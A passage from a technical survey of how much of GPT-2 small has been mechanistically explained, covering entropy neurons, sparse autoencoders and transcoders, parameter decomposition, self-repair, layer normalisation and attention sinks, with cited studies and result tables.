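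Neuron 2378 in layer 11 is one of the strongest neurons. It slightly increases the loss when the model's prediction is right, but reduces it when the model is confidently wrong. In one text, GPT-2 small was wrongly confident that "Mes" would continue as "Mesotherapy", and the neuron reduced the resulting loss.

The neuron is also active when text repeats. Stolfo and colleagues gave the model 100 tokens and then repeated them. The model becomes very confident during the second half, and stopping the neuron from rising above its earlier average cut the entropy by up to a further 70%. They then effectively turned off induction heads by forcing them to attend only to the first token. Turning off head 5.1 made the neuron much less active, and turning off heads 5.5 and 6.9 as well brought its activity close to the level before the repetition. The induction heads evidently signal that text is repeating,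 and the neuron responds by holding down the model's confidence.

This is a rare case in which researchers have traced a connection between particular heads and a particular neuron and can explain why the connection is useful. The explanation covers the neuron's behaviour on repeated text, but there is less evidence about what activates it on other text. Stolfo and colleagues also describe neurons that move a model's predictions towards or away from each token's general frequency in the language. They studied these neurons mainly in another model, Pythia 410M, and also found some in GPT-2 small.

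### Automatic labels, and one layer by hand

In 2023 OpenAI used GPT-4 to write a short description of what activates each neuron in a model and to score how well the description accounted for the neuron's activity. The company released descriptions for "all 307,200 neurons in GPT-2". That number matches the largest GPT-2 model, which has 48 layers of 6,400 neurons, so the descriptions do not apply to GPT-2 small.

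Just over 1,000 neurons, about a third of one percent, had a label that scored at least 0.8. OpenAI said that the vast majority of labels scored poorly and that most of the well-explained neurons were not very interesting. Like the "French text" label, even the high-scoring labels leave out how a neuron affects the rest of the model. One short label may also be too little to describe a neuron with several roles. *Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space* (Avrahamy, Gur-Arieh and Geva, 2026) studies larger models and splits each neuron's weights into several concepts.

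One researcher set out to reverse-engineer GPT-2 small by hand, using the weights rather than examples of text. He or she started from layer 0, the first layer, which is the natural place to begin because the vector at each position before the attention step depends only on the token and the position, not on combinations of words.

The researcher found that the model keeps position and token information mostly apart. About 55 of the 768 dimensions are devoted to position, and roughly 670 carry information about the token. Most of the position dimensions either change steadily in one direction through the text or repeat in waves every 512 tokens. Keeping only the 60 most important dimensions of the position table hardly changed the loss. The steadily changing dimensions let heads favour recent tokens, and most heads in the first layer appear to use them this way, though head 0.5 favours the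 first position.

Even here, the analysis needed approximations. The layer norm mixes token and position information that is then hard to separate, and ignoring this made the calculated attention scores in one example too low by 0.5 to 1. The researcher argued that comparisons between tokens would still hold, because attention depends only on differences between scores. This argument does not apply to the first layer's MLP, where the absolute values matter, and the researcher left that problem for later.

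### How many neurons have a tested account

None of these studies gives a total for how many neurons in GPT-2 small have been explained, but the number is clearly tiny. Hanna and colleagues studied ten neurons in MLP 10, but explained their role only in sentences about years. Those ten and the six entropy neurons make up about 0.04% of the model's 36,864 neurons. The token-frequency neurons would add a few more.

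A much more generous count would include every universal neuron, assuming that a neuron found in several models has a meaning someone could state, and would raise the share to about 4%. But those neurons belong to a retrained copy, most of the published descriptions come from GPT-2 medium, and describing when a neuron is active doesn't explain what its activity does. The part-by-part approach has made the least progress on the MLPs, where there is the most to explain because they hold nearly half of the model's parameters.

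## Splitting the model into learned parts

GPT-2 small consists of attention heads and MLP neurons, but each head or neuron need not have one distinct function. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, list three observations that led many researchers away from studying models neuron by neuron. Single neurons respond to many unrelated inputs. The way a model represents a concept seems to change from layer to layer, which makes it hard to relate neurons in different layers. And some computations, such as recalling a fact, seem to involve many neurons. Heads pose similar problems, since most of those in GPT-2 small do several jobs, and several heads often share one job, as the name movers do.

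In late 2026 some researchers argued that the field had given up on neurons too early. Shone and Dunlap looked at what each neuron adds to a model's output as well as at the texts that activate it. One neuron in a Llama model responds to unrelated texts, about the author of the fourth Gospel and about the password-cracking tool John the Ripper, and adds "John" to the output for both. A neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata blames much of the early evidence against neurons on weak tools and the flawed architecture of an old image model. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) describe neurons as sparse, predictable and easy to describe concisely. But they studied neurons with a gating mechanism that GPT-2 small lacks, so their results may not apply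 to it.

The main alternatives to heads and neurons all involve further training. Researchers train a dictionary to describe a model's activations, a set of simple pieces that add up to its weights, or a new model whose parts are easier to read.

### Dictionaries for activations

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) describes the activations at one place in a model. Let x be a vector of activations, such as the 768 numbers in the residual stream at one token. The SAE has a dictionary with far more than 768 entries, because superposition implies that the model may represent far more than 768 features. Each entry i has an input direction eᵢ, an output direction dᵢ and a constant cᵢ. The SAE first computes how active each entry is:

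fᵢ = max(0, eᵢ · x + cᵢ)

It then tries to rebuild the original vector from the output directions, with one shared constant b:

x̂ = b + Σ fᵢdᵢ

Training adjusts all these numbers to reduce

|x − x̂|² + λ Σ fᵢ

The first term penalises errors in the rebuilt vector and the second penalises activity, so the SAE learns to rebuild each vector from a few entries. Training also has to limit the length of the output directions, or the SAE could avoid the penalty by making them long and the activities small. A larger λ leaves fewer entries active but makes the rebuilt vector less accurate. Some versions fix the number of active entries instead. *Cross-Layer TopK* (2026) pools the entries of all layers and keeps only the most active, so a layer can use more entries at tokens where it needs them.

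An SAE describes what information is present at one place in the model but not how the model computed it. According to *Transcoders find interpretable LLM feature circuits*, an SAE feature typically combines a very large number of neurons, each with its own nonlinearity. Tracing how one feature produces another through an MLP therefore requires accounting for all of these neurons.

A transcoder avoids this by taking the MLP's input as x and learning to predict the MLP's output, y, instead of copying x. It is in effect a wider MLP with few active neurons, and it can stand in for the original. If feature i in an earlier layer writes in the direction dᵢ, and feature j in a later layer reads in the direction eⱼ, the direct effect of i on j is

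fᵢ × (dᵢ · eⱼ)

apart from the layer norm. The activity fᵢ depends on the text, but the product dᵢ · eⱼ is the same for every text, so a researcher can read it off once. A summary from MATS, a research training programme, reports transcoders for models with 120 million, 410 million and 1.4 billion parameters. They did at least as well as SAEs in sparsity, faithfulness and interpretability. Learned dictionaries can also trace the behaviours that earlier researchers had traced through heads and neurons. *Automatically Identifying Local and Global Circuits with Linear Computation Graphs* (2024) used them on GPT-2 small for closing brackets, induction and indirect objects.

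No dictionary of this kind copies the model exactly. The MLP's true output is

y = b + Σ fᵢdᵢ + ε

where ε is the error, the part the dictionary misses. It differs at every token and comes with no explanation. The error can be small when a dictionary replaces only one layer's output, as it was for the best of the attention SAEs of Kissane and colleagues. Replacing every layer at once is a harder test, because each layer then has to work with the errors of the layers before it.

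### Greater-than, with 590,000 features

In *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism*, researchers at the interpretability company Goodfire replaced all 12 MLPs of GPT-2 small at once with cross-layer transcoders, following a method published by Anthropic. Each feature in a cross-layer transcoder reads from the residual stream at one layer and contributes to the outputs of that layer's MLP and all later ones. This simplifies the resulting circuits because one feature can replace a chain of similar features in successive layers.

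Goodfire's dictionary has 49,152 features per layer and 589,824 in total, or 16 for every MLP neuron in GPT-2 small. An average of 79 are active. Each feature has an input direction and an output direction for every layer it writes to, which gives the dictionary about 3.4 billion parameters, 60 times as many as the MLPs it replaces. A later update on the Transformer Circuits Thread raises this excess as a concern about transcoders in general, and tries replacing MLPs with a sparse mixture of linear transformations instead.

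With every MLP replaced, the model had a token accuracy of 59%, which presumably means that its top prediction matched GPT-2 small's for 59% of tokens. To study a particular prompt, the researchers therefore used a local replacement model, which adds the error back at every layer. It reproduces the original output exactly, but only because it includes these errors, which remain unexplained. They appear as separate nodes in the attribution graph, a diagram of how strongly the features influenced one another and the output. The attention heads are not part of the dictionary and run as before.

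Goodfire tested the method on the greater-than task, using the prompt "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17". The researchers took the 16 features with the most influence on each of the ten most likely next tokens. They then varied the start year and calculated how much each feature raised or lowered the score of every possible end year.

Several of the features concern large numbers. One in layer 8 is most active just before later years in texts full of dates, including a date in Roman numerals. On the test prompts, however, it mainly made end years above 60 more likely, almost regardless of the start year, so it would raise the probability of 62 even after 90. Another feature was active only for start years from 06 to 14 and made end years between 10 and about 30 more likely. A third was active only for 11. One influential feature made small numbers more likely, which is the opposite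 of what the task requires.

The method also revealed features that Hanna and colleagues had not reported in their study of the same task. One favoured even end years when the start year was odd. In ordinary text, this feature is most active just before the second half of a contrasting pair, such as "pros and cons". Goodfire suggests it represents opposition in general. Another feature favoured multiples of five.

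This analysis took much less manual work than the original experiments, but its account is less tidy than the one based on neurons. For many features, the texts that activated them most suggested a different role than their calculated effects on end years did. Goodfire could not explain this mismatch, though it may be because the calculation treated each feature in isolation. The researchers also chose the clearest examples by hand, from features selected on a single prompt. They did not work out how the features together set the right cutoff for every start year, the question Hanna and colleagues had left open.

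### Replacing attention as well

A dictionary for the MLPs leaves out GPT-2 small's attention heads. *Tracing Feature Circuits* (nuppal, 2026), a LessWrong post from 17 November, describes an attempt to replace every attention and MLP block in GPT-2 with transcoders. An ordinary transcoder handles one token at a time, but attention moves information between tokens, so nuppal used separate designs for the QK part of the heads, the values they copy and the MLPs.

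The QK design has one set of features for the token that is looking (the query) and another for the tokens it might attend to (the keys). About 10 to 20 features are active per token, with more in later layers. For each head, the active query features add up to a vector q̂ and the active key features to a vector k̂, and the attention score is

score = q̂ · k̂ / 8

where 8 is the square root of the 64 numbers that each head works with. Multiplying this out gives one term for every pair of active features. One term might, for instance, show that a head attends from verbs to place names. With 15 features active on each side there are 225 such terms for a single head and a single pair of tokens, plus a few from the constants.

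This approach could explain why a head attends where it does, which the dictionaries for MLPs and for attention outputs do not. But nuppal aims only to choose one behaviour of GPT-2 and find the features that produce it, rather than to explain the model completely.

### Feature splitting

A larger dictionary usually gives a smaller error, but it also divides broad features into narrower ones, which researchers call feature splitting. A small dictionary might have one feature for French text, whereas a larger one might have separate features for French recipes, French news and French verbs. In the extreme case, a dictionary could have one entry for every text in its training data, which would reproduce the model's behaviour on those texts without revealing any general rule.

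Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, compared transcoders with about 4,000 and about 32,000 features on a four-layer language model. Nearly all the features were in use at both sizes, so the larger transcoders found about eight times as many. The researchers concluded from the features' directions that the larger transcoders were splitting existing features rather than finding new ones.

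Splitting makes the narrow features in Goodfire's dictionary hard to interpret. If one feature handles only the start year 11, there are probably others for other years, as Goodfire suggests. GPT-2 small may have memorised which numbers follow each start year, a possibility that Hanna and colleagues could not rule out, or it may have a more general rule that the dictionary broke into cases. Researchers cannot tell which is true from the features alone. Splitting also means that GPT-2 small has no fixed number of features, so researchers cannot claim to have explained a certain share of them.

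Some transcoder features may not be new units. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) finds that many are "neurons in disguise". It compares transcoders with a simpler method that keeps the model's own neurons but allows only a few to be active at once. The transcoders copied the outputs of individual MLPs about as well as some versions of the simpler method. But when transcoders replaced the MLPs in the model, they changed its predictions substantially more than any version of the simpler method did.

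### Splitting the weights instead

Dictionaries describe activations, which are the results of a model's computation. Parameter decomposition splits up the weights that perform it. Each weight matrix W becomes a sum of simple pieces:

W = Σ U꜀V꜀ᵀ

Each piece c responds to one direction in its input, V꜀, and writes in one direction, U꜀. A matrix can have more pieces than it has rows or columns, which allows superposition. A piece of an attention matrix can also span several heads.

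A matrix can be written as a sum in infinitely many ways, so Bushnaq and colleagues train the pieces to meet four requirements. The pieces must be parameter-faithful, which means they add up to the model's actual weights. They must be minimal, so that as few as possible are needed for any one prediction. They must be mechanistically faithful, which means the needed pieces still give the right output whichever of the others are present. They must also be simple, because otherwise the whole model could count as a single piece.

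For each token, a second network estimates how much the model needs each piece, as a number g꜀ between 0 and 1. The researchers then run the model with altered weights:

W′ = Σ m꜀U꜀V꜀ᵀ, where g꜀ ≤ m꜀ ≤ 1

A piece with g꜀ = 1 has to stay at full strength, while a piece with g꜀ = 0 can take any strength from zero to full, and the output should not change. One training penalty keeps the total of the g꜀ values low, for minimality. Another is slightly larger for one piece that the model needs half the time than for two pieces that it needs a quarter of the time each, which encourages the method to put unrelated jobs in separate pieces.

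Requiring the output to stay the same for every selection of the other pieces is much stricter than requiring it only when they are all switched off together. Suppose two pieces push the output in opposite directions and cancel out. Removing both changes nothing, but removing only one changes the output, so the method must count both as needed. The stricter test also rules out cheating by making a separate piece for each text in the training data, which gives the right output for that text alone, and declaring all the others unneeded there. The output would be perfect with the others off, but switching some of them on would spoil it.

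There are too many selections to try them all, and random ones rarely include the worst. Bushnaq and colleagues therefore use adversarial ablation, in which an optimiser searches for the most damaging strengths to give the unneeded pieces. They train the decomposition against these strengths as well as random ones. When they trained without the adversary, they could find strengths that made the output worse than random guessing.

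### Two sentences in GPT-2 small

In *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models*, Christensen and Smith (2025) applied an earlier version of the method, without the adversary, to GPT-2 small. They used only two sentences, "Kobe Bryant plays the sport of basketball" and "Tiger Woods plays the sport of golf", which the model completes correctly. The decomposition needed 96 pieces for the two together.

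In the first layer's MLP, two pieces were active only for the tokens "obe" and "Bryant" in the basketball player's name, and another only for "Woods". Suppressing the directions of these pieces in the original GPT-2 small made the correct sport much less likely for that athlete but had little effect on the other athlete's. For Bryant, suppressing both pieces lowered the probability of basketball most, perhaps because "Kobe" alone already suggests the sport. With the "Woods" piece suppressed, the model still completed "The most famous athlete in golf is" with "Tiger Woods", so the piece seems to link the athlete to the sport but not the sport to the athlete.

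Christensen and Smith describe the 96 pieces as 99% smaller than the whole model. That figure applies only to two sentences, and GPT-2 small presumably needs other pieces for other text. They also point out that an attention head with no active pieces still runs and spreads its attention evenly, so the count leaves out some of what the model does. With so little text, training might also build a new, simpler circuit out of the unused pieces instead of finding the model's own. To discourage this, they replaced only a random subset of the layers at a time. They tested the suppression, but not the decomposition itself, on 100 other statements of fact.

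### A four-layer model in 10,000 pieces

Bushnaq and colleagues later decomposed a whole language model, though not GPT-2 small. Their model has four layers instead of 12 and about 67 million parameters, but its residual stream and MLPs are as wide as GPT-2 small's. They split 24 weight matrices, which hold 28 million parameters, and left the embeddings alone. The method could use up to 38,912 pieces but used only about 10,000, and the model needed an average of 205 of these at each token.

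The table shows how well the model predicts text with different pieces switched on. The last column, a version of the compute score described earlier, gives the share of its training the model had completed when it reached the same loss.

| Pieces switched on | Loss | Share of training compute |
|---|---|---|
| Original weights | 2.71 | 100% |
| All pieces | 2.72 | 82% |
| Needed pieces, the rest at random strengths | 2.84 | 27% |
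| Needed pieces only | 2.94 | 12% |

Using only the needed pieces raises the loss by just 0.23, but the model then predicts no better than it did an eighth of the way through training. Few studies report this fraction. In one that does, replacing a single layer of GPT-4 with an SAE of 16 million features gave 10%. Bushnaq and colleagues think their result compares favourably, since they split every layer, but the two models are too different for the comparison to mean much.

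The results are worse under adversarial ablation. The KL divergence from the original predictions was 0.83 when the optimiser had 20 steps to find harmful settings, 3.8 with 80 steps, and 40 with 320 steps. A model that gave every token the same probability would score no more than about 10.8, so the optimiser can make the output far worse than uniform guessing without changing anything the method marks as needed.

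An explanation may not need to be perfectly robust. If each of many unneeded pieces adds a little noise, the noise normally cancels out, but an adversary could prevent this by removing only the pieces whose noise is negative. Bushnaq and colleagues limit this adversary by making the optimiser use the same settings for many texts, but they do not know how much robustness an explanation needs.

### Comparison with transcoders

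Transcoders usually learn to copy each layer's output, whereas parameter decomposition learns to preserve the model's final predictions. When Bushnaq and colleagues replaced all four MLPs, their method did less damage than ordinary transcoders at the same level of sparsity. For a fairer comparison, they also trained transcoders to preserve the final predictions, and their method's advantage disappeared.

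These transcoders had a different weakness: they worked best on the kind of input they were trained on. The researchers trained some on clean inputs from the original model and others on inputs that included the errors of earlier transcoders, then tested both kinds under both conditions. The table gives the increase in loss.

| Method | Tested as trained | Tested the other way |
|---|---|---|
| Transcoders trained on clean inputs | 0.18 | 2.9–3.5 |
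| Transcoders trained on inputs with errors | 0.32 | 1.6–2.2 |

Parameter decomposition raised the loss by 0.32 to 0.42 under either condition. A transcoder that computed the same function as its MLP would also give similar results under both. The transcoders instead learned to compensate for a particular pattern of errors, so their low scores under familiar conditions overstate how faithfully they copy the model.

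Parameter decomposition also avoided the equivalent of feature splitting. The number of pieces in use stayed between about 6,500 and 7,000 whether there was room for half, the same, twice or four times as many pieces as in the main run. This count uses a stricter threshold than the earlier figure of 10,000. If the same held for GPT-2 small, researchers would have a stable list of parts to work through, which dictionaries have not given them.

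The pieces were about as easy to interpret as the features of ordinary transcoders. Bushnaq and colleagues tested this by showing a language model five texts, four of which activated the same piece or feature, and asking it to pick out the fifth. The pieces did well only after they ignored cases where a piece had very low importance.

In the attention layers, most pieces extended across several heads. In the second layer, one query piece and one key piece together made the model attend to recent tokens. Both were strongest in the head that researchers would normally call the previous-token head, but they also acted in other heads, so an account of that one head would have covered only part of the mechanism. Removing the pair's contribution eliminated attention to recent tokens in every head in the layer that had attended strongly to them.

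### A princess and a bracket

Bushnaq and colleagues traced two predictions through the whole model. After "The princess lost", the model gives " her" a probability of 59%. They looked for the smallest set of pieces that preserved this prediction, first without the adversary. Six pieces were enough, and they formed two paths. In one, the general mechanism for attending to the previous token carried the information that a princess is female from "princess" to "lost". The other responded to the verb and raised the scores of pronouns.

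The six pieces gave " her" a probability of 90%, more than the full model did. But when an adversary could set the strengths of the other pieces, the probability fell below 0.05%. The six pieces are enough to produce " her", but they do not prevent the rest of the model from making other words more likely. When the researchers repeated the search with the adversary included, they needed 150 pieces, and even then the adversary could lower the probability to 44%.

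The same search on "The prince lost" found 160 pieces, 95 of which also appeared at the same positions in the set for the princess, but the path that carried femaleness was missing. When the researchers ran the princess sentence with only the six most basic pieces for the prince, the model predicted " his". They interpret this as suggesting that the model uses male pronouns by default.

The other case was predicting a closing bracket. After "< u , v", the model assigns 55% probability to ">". The search found 158 pieces with the adversary, whereas 14 appeared to be enough without it. Most of the 158 seemed to specialise in closing brackets or similar marks. Attention in the second and third layers carried information about the opening bracket forward. Removing the third layer's contribution at "v" cut the probability of ">" to 2% and raised that of ")" from 8% to 28%, so the model still gave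 weight to a closing bracket, but of the wrong kind.

Both cases cast doubt on small circuits in general. A search only for sufficient parts tends to find a short, readable answer, and Bushnaq and colleagues think much of the earlier work on circuits has this problem. They did not try to explain all 150 pieces for the princess, so even this one word in a four-layer model is only partly explained.

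### Cost and limits of the decomposition

Training the decomposition took 400,000 steps, each with 64 texts of 512 tokens, or 13 billion tokens in total. That is a quarter of the 52 billion used to train the model, but each token took more compute because every step ran the model several times to search for harmful settings and also trained the network that estimates which pieces are needed. That network's residual stream is 2,048 numbers wide, compared with the model's 768. If its input and output layers are ordinary matrices, those two layers alone have about 136 million parameters, twice as many as the whole model. Researchers also have to tune several settings by hand for each new model.

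Bushnaq and colleagues list other limits. Their method approximates simplicity by how many pieces are needed and how often, because nobody has a general measure of how simple a computation is. They traced only a few paths by hand and would need to automate this work to cover more of the model. They also changed one piece to make the model complete every emoticon as a surprised face. The edit worked, but conventional fine-tuning on 947 examples achieved the same change with fewer side effects, even though they had picked a task that suited their method.

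### Training a model to be readable

OpenAI trains weight-sparse transformers, in which most weights are zero, from scratch so that it doesn't have to take apart a tangled network. In *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, Leo Gao contrasts the resulting circuits with GPT-2 small's indirect-object circuit, which has 26 heads of 64 channels each, or 1,664 channels in total. In the sparse models, about half a dozen channels and neurons can account for a behaviour that Gao considers roughly as complex, and a person can often understand such a circuit fully in a day.

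OpenAI explained a new model rather than GPT-2, and Gao acknowledges in a footnote that this makes the two results harder to compare. GPT-2 small was not trained to keep its connections few, so it may do the same tasks in a way that has no short description. The sparse models show that a network can perform some language tasks with simple circuits, but they do not increase the share of GPT-2 small that anyone has explained.

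Gao suggests two ways to close the gap. Researchers could train a sparse model alongside an existing one and tie their internal representations together on a narrow range of text. Or they could make only part of a network sparse and train it so that a chosen behaviour stays in that part. Gao guesses that extending the method to existing models is feasible, but leaves this to future work.

Even the sparse models are far from fully explained. Gao says that neurons and connections picked at random are generally much harder to interpret than those in the published circuits. Gao also does not expect this method to scale to frontier models. The nearer goal is an interpretable version of GPT-1, GPT-2's predecessor, from which researchers could learn how to build an interpretable GPT-2.

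### Parts without explanations

A list of learned parts, like a circuit, is not yet an explanation. Bushnaq and colleagues make this point about their own attribution graphs, which record how strongly one part influenced another on a particular text. Nobody could calculate the model's output from such a graph, because it does not give the rule by which the parts interact.

Reading the interactions between features from the weights is difficult even when the features are good. A researcher can multiply out the weights to see how strongly one feature would affect another, but there are 2.4 billion such pairs between two layers of Goodfire's dictionary. *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* (Turner, Wu and Batson, 2026) explains why many of these connections may do nothing useful. Features have to share the limited dimensions of the residual stream, so even in a perfect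 set, two features that are never active together can have a strong connection in the weights.

Written descriptions of the parts can also fail when researchers use them to simulate those parts. *Partially Rewriting a Transformer in Natural Language* (2025) replaced one of a language model's MLPs with a transcoder and applied the label test described earlier, substituting activations estimated from the descriptions for the real ones. This raised the loss almost as much as setting the transcoder's whole output to zero. The features' output directions were unchanged, so the loss rose because the descriptions did not predict well enough when each feature is active and how strongly.

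## What in GPT-2 small is still unexplained

The table lists the best existing account of each kind of part in GPT-2 small and what that account omits. The QK and OV parts of attention have the same number of parameters.

| Part | Parameters | Best existing account | What it omits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token embeddings | 38.6 million (31%) | One row per token, used for both input and output | What most directions in the table mean to later layers |
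| Position embeddings | 0.8 million (0.6%) | About 60 dimensions, changing steadily or in waves, carry nearly all the useful information | Most uses of position after the first layer |
| Attention, QK | 14.2 million (11%) | A Python program for each head, with an average overlap of 61% or 69% | Which features make a head attend where it does |
| Attention, OV | 14.2 million (11%) | Dictionaries of what heads write, recovering 76–99% of the loss one layer at a time | The less prominent jobs of most heads |
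| MLPs | 56.7 million (46%) | Learned dictionaries, and tested accounts of a few neurons | Stored facts and word sequences, and most neurons' effects |
| Layer norms | 38,400 (0.03%) | An exact formula | How rescaling changes the effect of every other part |

The percentages in the third column come from different tests, so adding them up does not give the share of the model explained. The parameter counts are also a poor guide to how much each gap matters. For example, the layer norms have almost no parameters but affect everything the heads and MLPs do.

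### Why heads attend where they do

The information an attention head copies from a token depends only on that token, but where the head attends depends on pairs of features, one from each of two tokens. *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (2026) defines a fixed strength for every possible pair, determined by the head's weights. With a dictionary of 24,576 features, each head has about 600 million of these strengths, and the 144 heads together have about 87 billion. Most of the pairs may never occur in real text, but the weights alone do not show which ones do.

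Lee, Belinkov and colleagues (2026) write in *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* that researchers lack tools to explain why a model attends to a particular token. They propose splitting the query-key (QK) part of attention into a few directions along which the features of the attending and attended tokens must align.

*Extracting Rule-based Descriptions of Attention Features in Transformers* (2025) tries to describe attention features in GPT-2 small as rules. Some of these features depend on a balance between inputs that raise a head's response and inputs that lower it, and the paper has no readable way to write that balance down. It also finds that the features that determine where a head attends may differ from those that matter for what it copies.

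*Weights Read and Write Features* (2026) applies parameter decomposition to two heads in the indirect-object circuit. It identifies the pieces of head 4.11 that do most to reproduce its attention from "went" back to "John" and traces how they connect to head 5.5, where several pieces perform induction. This explains more than the original circuit did, but only for two of that circuit's 26 heads and one kind of sentence.

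The programs of Hayes and colleagues cover every head, but they generally fit GPT-2 small's early layers worse than its later ones. This is unfortunate because the later layers depend on the early layers' output.

### Facts and word sequences in the MLPs

The usual account treats an MLP as a store of keys and values. A neuron's input weights are the key, which matches some pattern in the residual stream, and its output vector is the value. *Interpreting Key Mechanisms of Factual Recall in Transformer-Based Language Models* (2024) studied models from GPT-2 small to the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2. It describes recall as applying a function: attention heads pass on an argument, such as a country, and MLPs help apply the function, such as finding the country's capital.

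This account describes the general procedure but does not list what GPT-2 small has stored, and the list may be long. *Understanding Factual Recall in Transformers via Associative Memories* (2024) proves that the number of associations an MLP can hold grows almost in proportion to its parameters. In its experiments, storing N associations took a network with m neurons and d inputs for which

m × d ∝ N log N

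For one MLP in GPT-2 small, m × d is 3,072 × 768, or about 2.4 million. If the constant of proportionality were 1, which is only an illustrative value, the MLP could hold about 190,000 associations, and all 12 could hold about 2.3 million. The MLPs also do other work, so they probably hold fewer associations than they could. But trained models seem to use their capacity well. According to *MLPs are Hebbians* (2026), studies consistently find that the number of facts they store grows with size at the best rate theory allows.

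An efficient store of unrelated facts has no short description. No rule predicts that Kobe Bryant played basketball, so a complete explanation would have to list that fact and all the others. Common word sequences, such as "pros and cons", would add many more entries to the list.

OpenAI never released WebText, the text it trained GPT-2 on. Researchers instead use OpenWebText, an imitation that others assembled by a similar method. They can test whether the model completes a sentence from OpenWebText, but they cannot be sure whether, or how often, that sentence appeared in the training data. This makes it hard to distinguish a memorised sequence from one that the model produces by applying a general rule.

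The first MLP is a special problem because zeroing its output raises GPT-2 small's loss from 3.12 to 132.27, according to *Enhancing Neural Network Interpretability with Feature-Aligned Sparse Autoencoders* (2024). Giving every token the same probability produces a loss of only 10.8, so a replacement MLP that left the model guessing uniformly would still recover 94% of the loss increase.

### Self-repair

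The backup name movers, which take over when researchers ablate the name movers, were the first known example of self-repair. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, measured the effect on ordinary text in several models, including GPT-2 small. They define it as

self-repair = change in the right token's logit − change in the head's direct effect

An attention head's direct effect is the amount the head itself adds to the logit of the correct token. If a head adds 0.5 and ablating it lowers the logit by only 0.2, the rest of the model has compensated for the other 0.3.

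Some of the repair comes from the last layer norm, which divides the residual stream by a measure of its length. A head that raises the right token's logit tends to write in the same direction as other parts of the model, so removing its output shortens the stream. The layer norm then divides by a smaller number, which scales up the contributions of the remaining parts. Suppose the right token has a logit of 10, of which the head contributes 0.5, and the smaller divisor raises everything else by 2%. Removing the head then lowers the logit by about 0.3 instead of 0.5, although no other head or neuron has changed.

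Rushing and Nanda estimate that this rescaling offsets around 30% of a head's direct effect. Elsewhere in the paper they give 30% as the rescaling's share of all self-repair, which is a different quantity. They warn that the figure is only rough.

In another mechanism, neurons that normally cancel part of a head's output have less to cancel when the head is removed, much as head 10.7 has less to suppress once the name movers are gone. A few neurons often account for most of an MLP layer's repair, but they differ from prompt to prompt. For one head in the model Pythia-160M, no neuron was among the ten most important for repair on more than 16% of the tokens examined.

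The amount of repair also varies greatly from one token to the next. It sometimes exceeds the original effect, so that ablating a useful head improves the prediction. Rushing and Nanda suggest that several heads may be able to do the same job, with later heads contributing less once an earlier one has done it. The backup name movers fit this idea, but previous-token and induction heads do not seem to have such substitutes.

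Self-repair makes ablation an unreliable measure of how much a part contributes. Rushing and Nanda think this is a limited problem for circuit research, which only has to decide whether a part matters, because repair is usually incomplete and the most important parts still stand out. It is a more serious problem for a complete explanation, which has to get the size of each contribution right. Holding the layer norm's divisor fixed during an ablation removes one source of repair but leaves the others.

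### Layer normalisation

The formula for a layer norm is

LN(x) = γ(x − μ)/σ + β

where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the 768 numbers in x, and γ and β are learned. Researchers can absorb everything except the division by σ into neighbouring weights. The division is the difficulty, because σ depends on everything that earlier parts have written. How much a head adds to a token's score therefore depends on what all the other heads and MLPs are doing.

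In *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) tested whether GPT-2 needs this step. They replaced σ with a fixed average in one layer norm at a time and trained the model briefly after each replacement. Removing all the layer norms at once ruined the model. The gradual process took 300 training steps for GPT-2 small. The table compares the result with the original model and with a copy that had the same training but kept its layer norms.

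| Version of GPT-2 small | Loss on OpenWebText | Loss on the Pile |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 3.101 | 2.845 |
| Further training only | 3.013 | 2.851 |
| Further training, layer norms removed | 3.080 | 2.885 |

The Pile is a large collection of varied text. Removing layer norm leaves a small gap in loss that longer training did not close. *Gated Normalization Removal and Scale Anchoring in Pre-Norm Transformers* (2026) reports losses in the same range for GPT-2 models that keep only the final layer norm.

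Removing GPT-2 small's layer norms makes one common measurement exact. Researchers usually estimate an attention head's direct effect by treating σ, the standard deviation that layer norm divides by, as fixed. Baroni and colleagues found that this estimate was off by an average of 49% of the effect's size in the original model, but had no error in the version without layer norms. Attribution patching, a fast approximation to activation patching, did not become more accurate, so other nonlinear steps must cause most of its errors.

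Removing the layer norms also changes how the model works. In GPT-2 medium, it made predictions overconfident and left the entropy neurons with no effect, as expected if they work through the final layer norm. An explanation of the altered model would therefore omit a mechanism that the original uses.

### The first token and very large activations

Many heads attend strongly to the first token, a pattern researchers call an attention sink. *A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2* (Ran-Milo, Ofek and Mendel, 2026) explains how it works in GPT-2 small.

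The first MLP turns the embedding of the first position into a vector with very large entries at three of its 768 coordinates (138, 378 and 447), each more than 15 standard deviations from the mean. In later layers, every head adds a fixed vector, the query bias, to each token's query. In most of these heads, the QK weights combine that bias with the three large entries to produce a high attention score. This greatly raises the attention score from every later token to the first position, by an amount that does not depend on the text.

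Ran-Milo and colleagues tested this by changing parts of the model and running it on 300 passages of prose, mathematics and code, each 40 tokens long. They measured the average attention from tokens in the second half of each passage to the first position, excluding the first three layers and the last layer.

| Change to the model | Attention to the first position |
|---|---|
| None | 56.3% |
| Set the query biases to zero | 25.1% |
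| Give the first position the second position's embedding | 1.7% |
| Stop the keys from reading the three large entries | 36.7% |
| Stop the keys from reading three random entries | 56.3% |
| Zero the first token's own embedding | 56.1% |

The last row shows that the position matters, not the word. But the first position still gets 45% of its original attention without the query biases, and 65% when the keys are computed without the large entries, so something else contributes. Baroni and colleagues found a similar result in GPT-2 medium. With the layer norms removed, the first token's vector was not longer than other tokens' vectors, but the share of heads that gave the first token at least 30% of their attention fell only from 55% to 45%.

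It is also unclear why GPT-2 small develops attention sinks, and Ran-Milo and colleagues do not claim to have settled the question. They point out that models without query biases, without MLPs or without position embeddings also develop sinks, so the mechanism in GPT-2 small cannot explain sinks in general.

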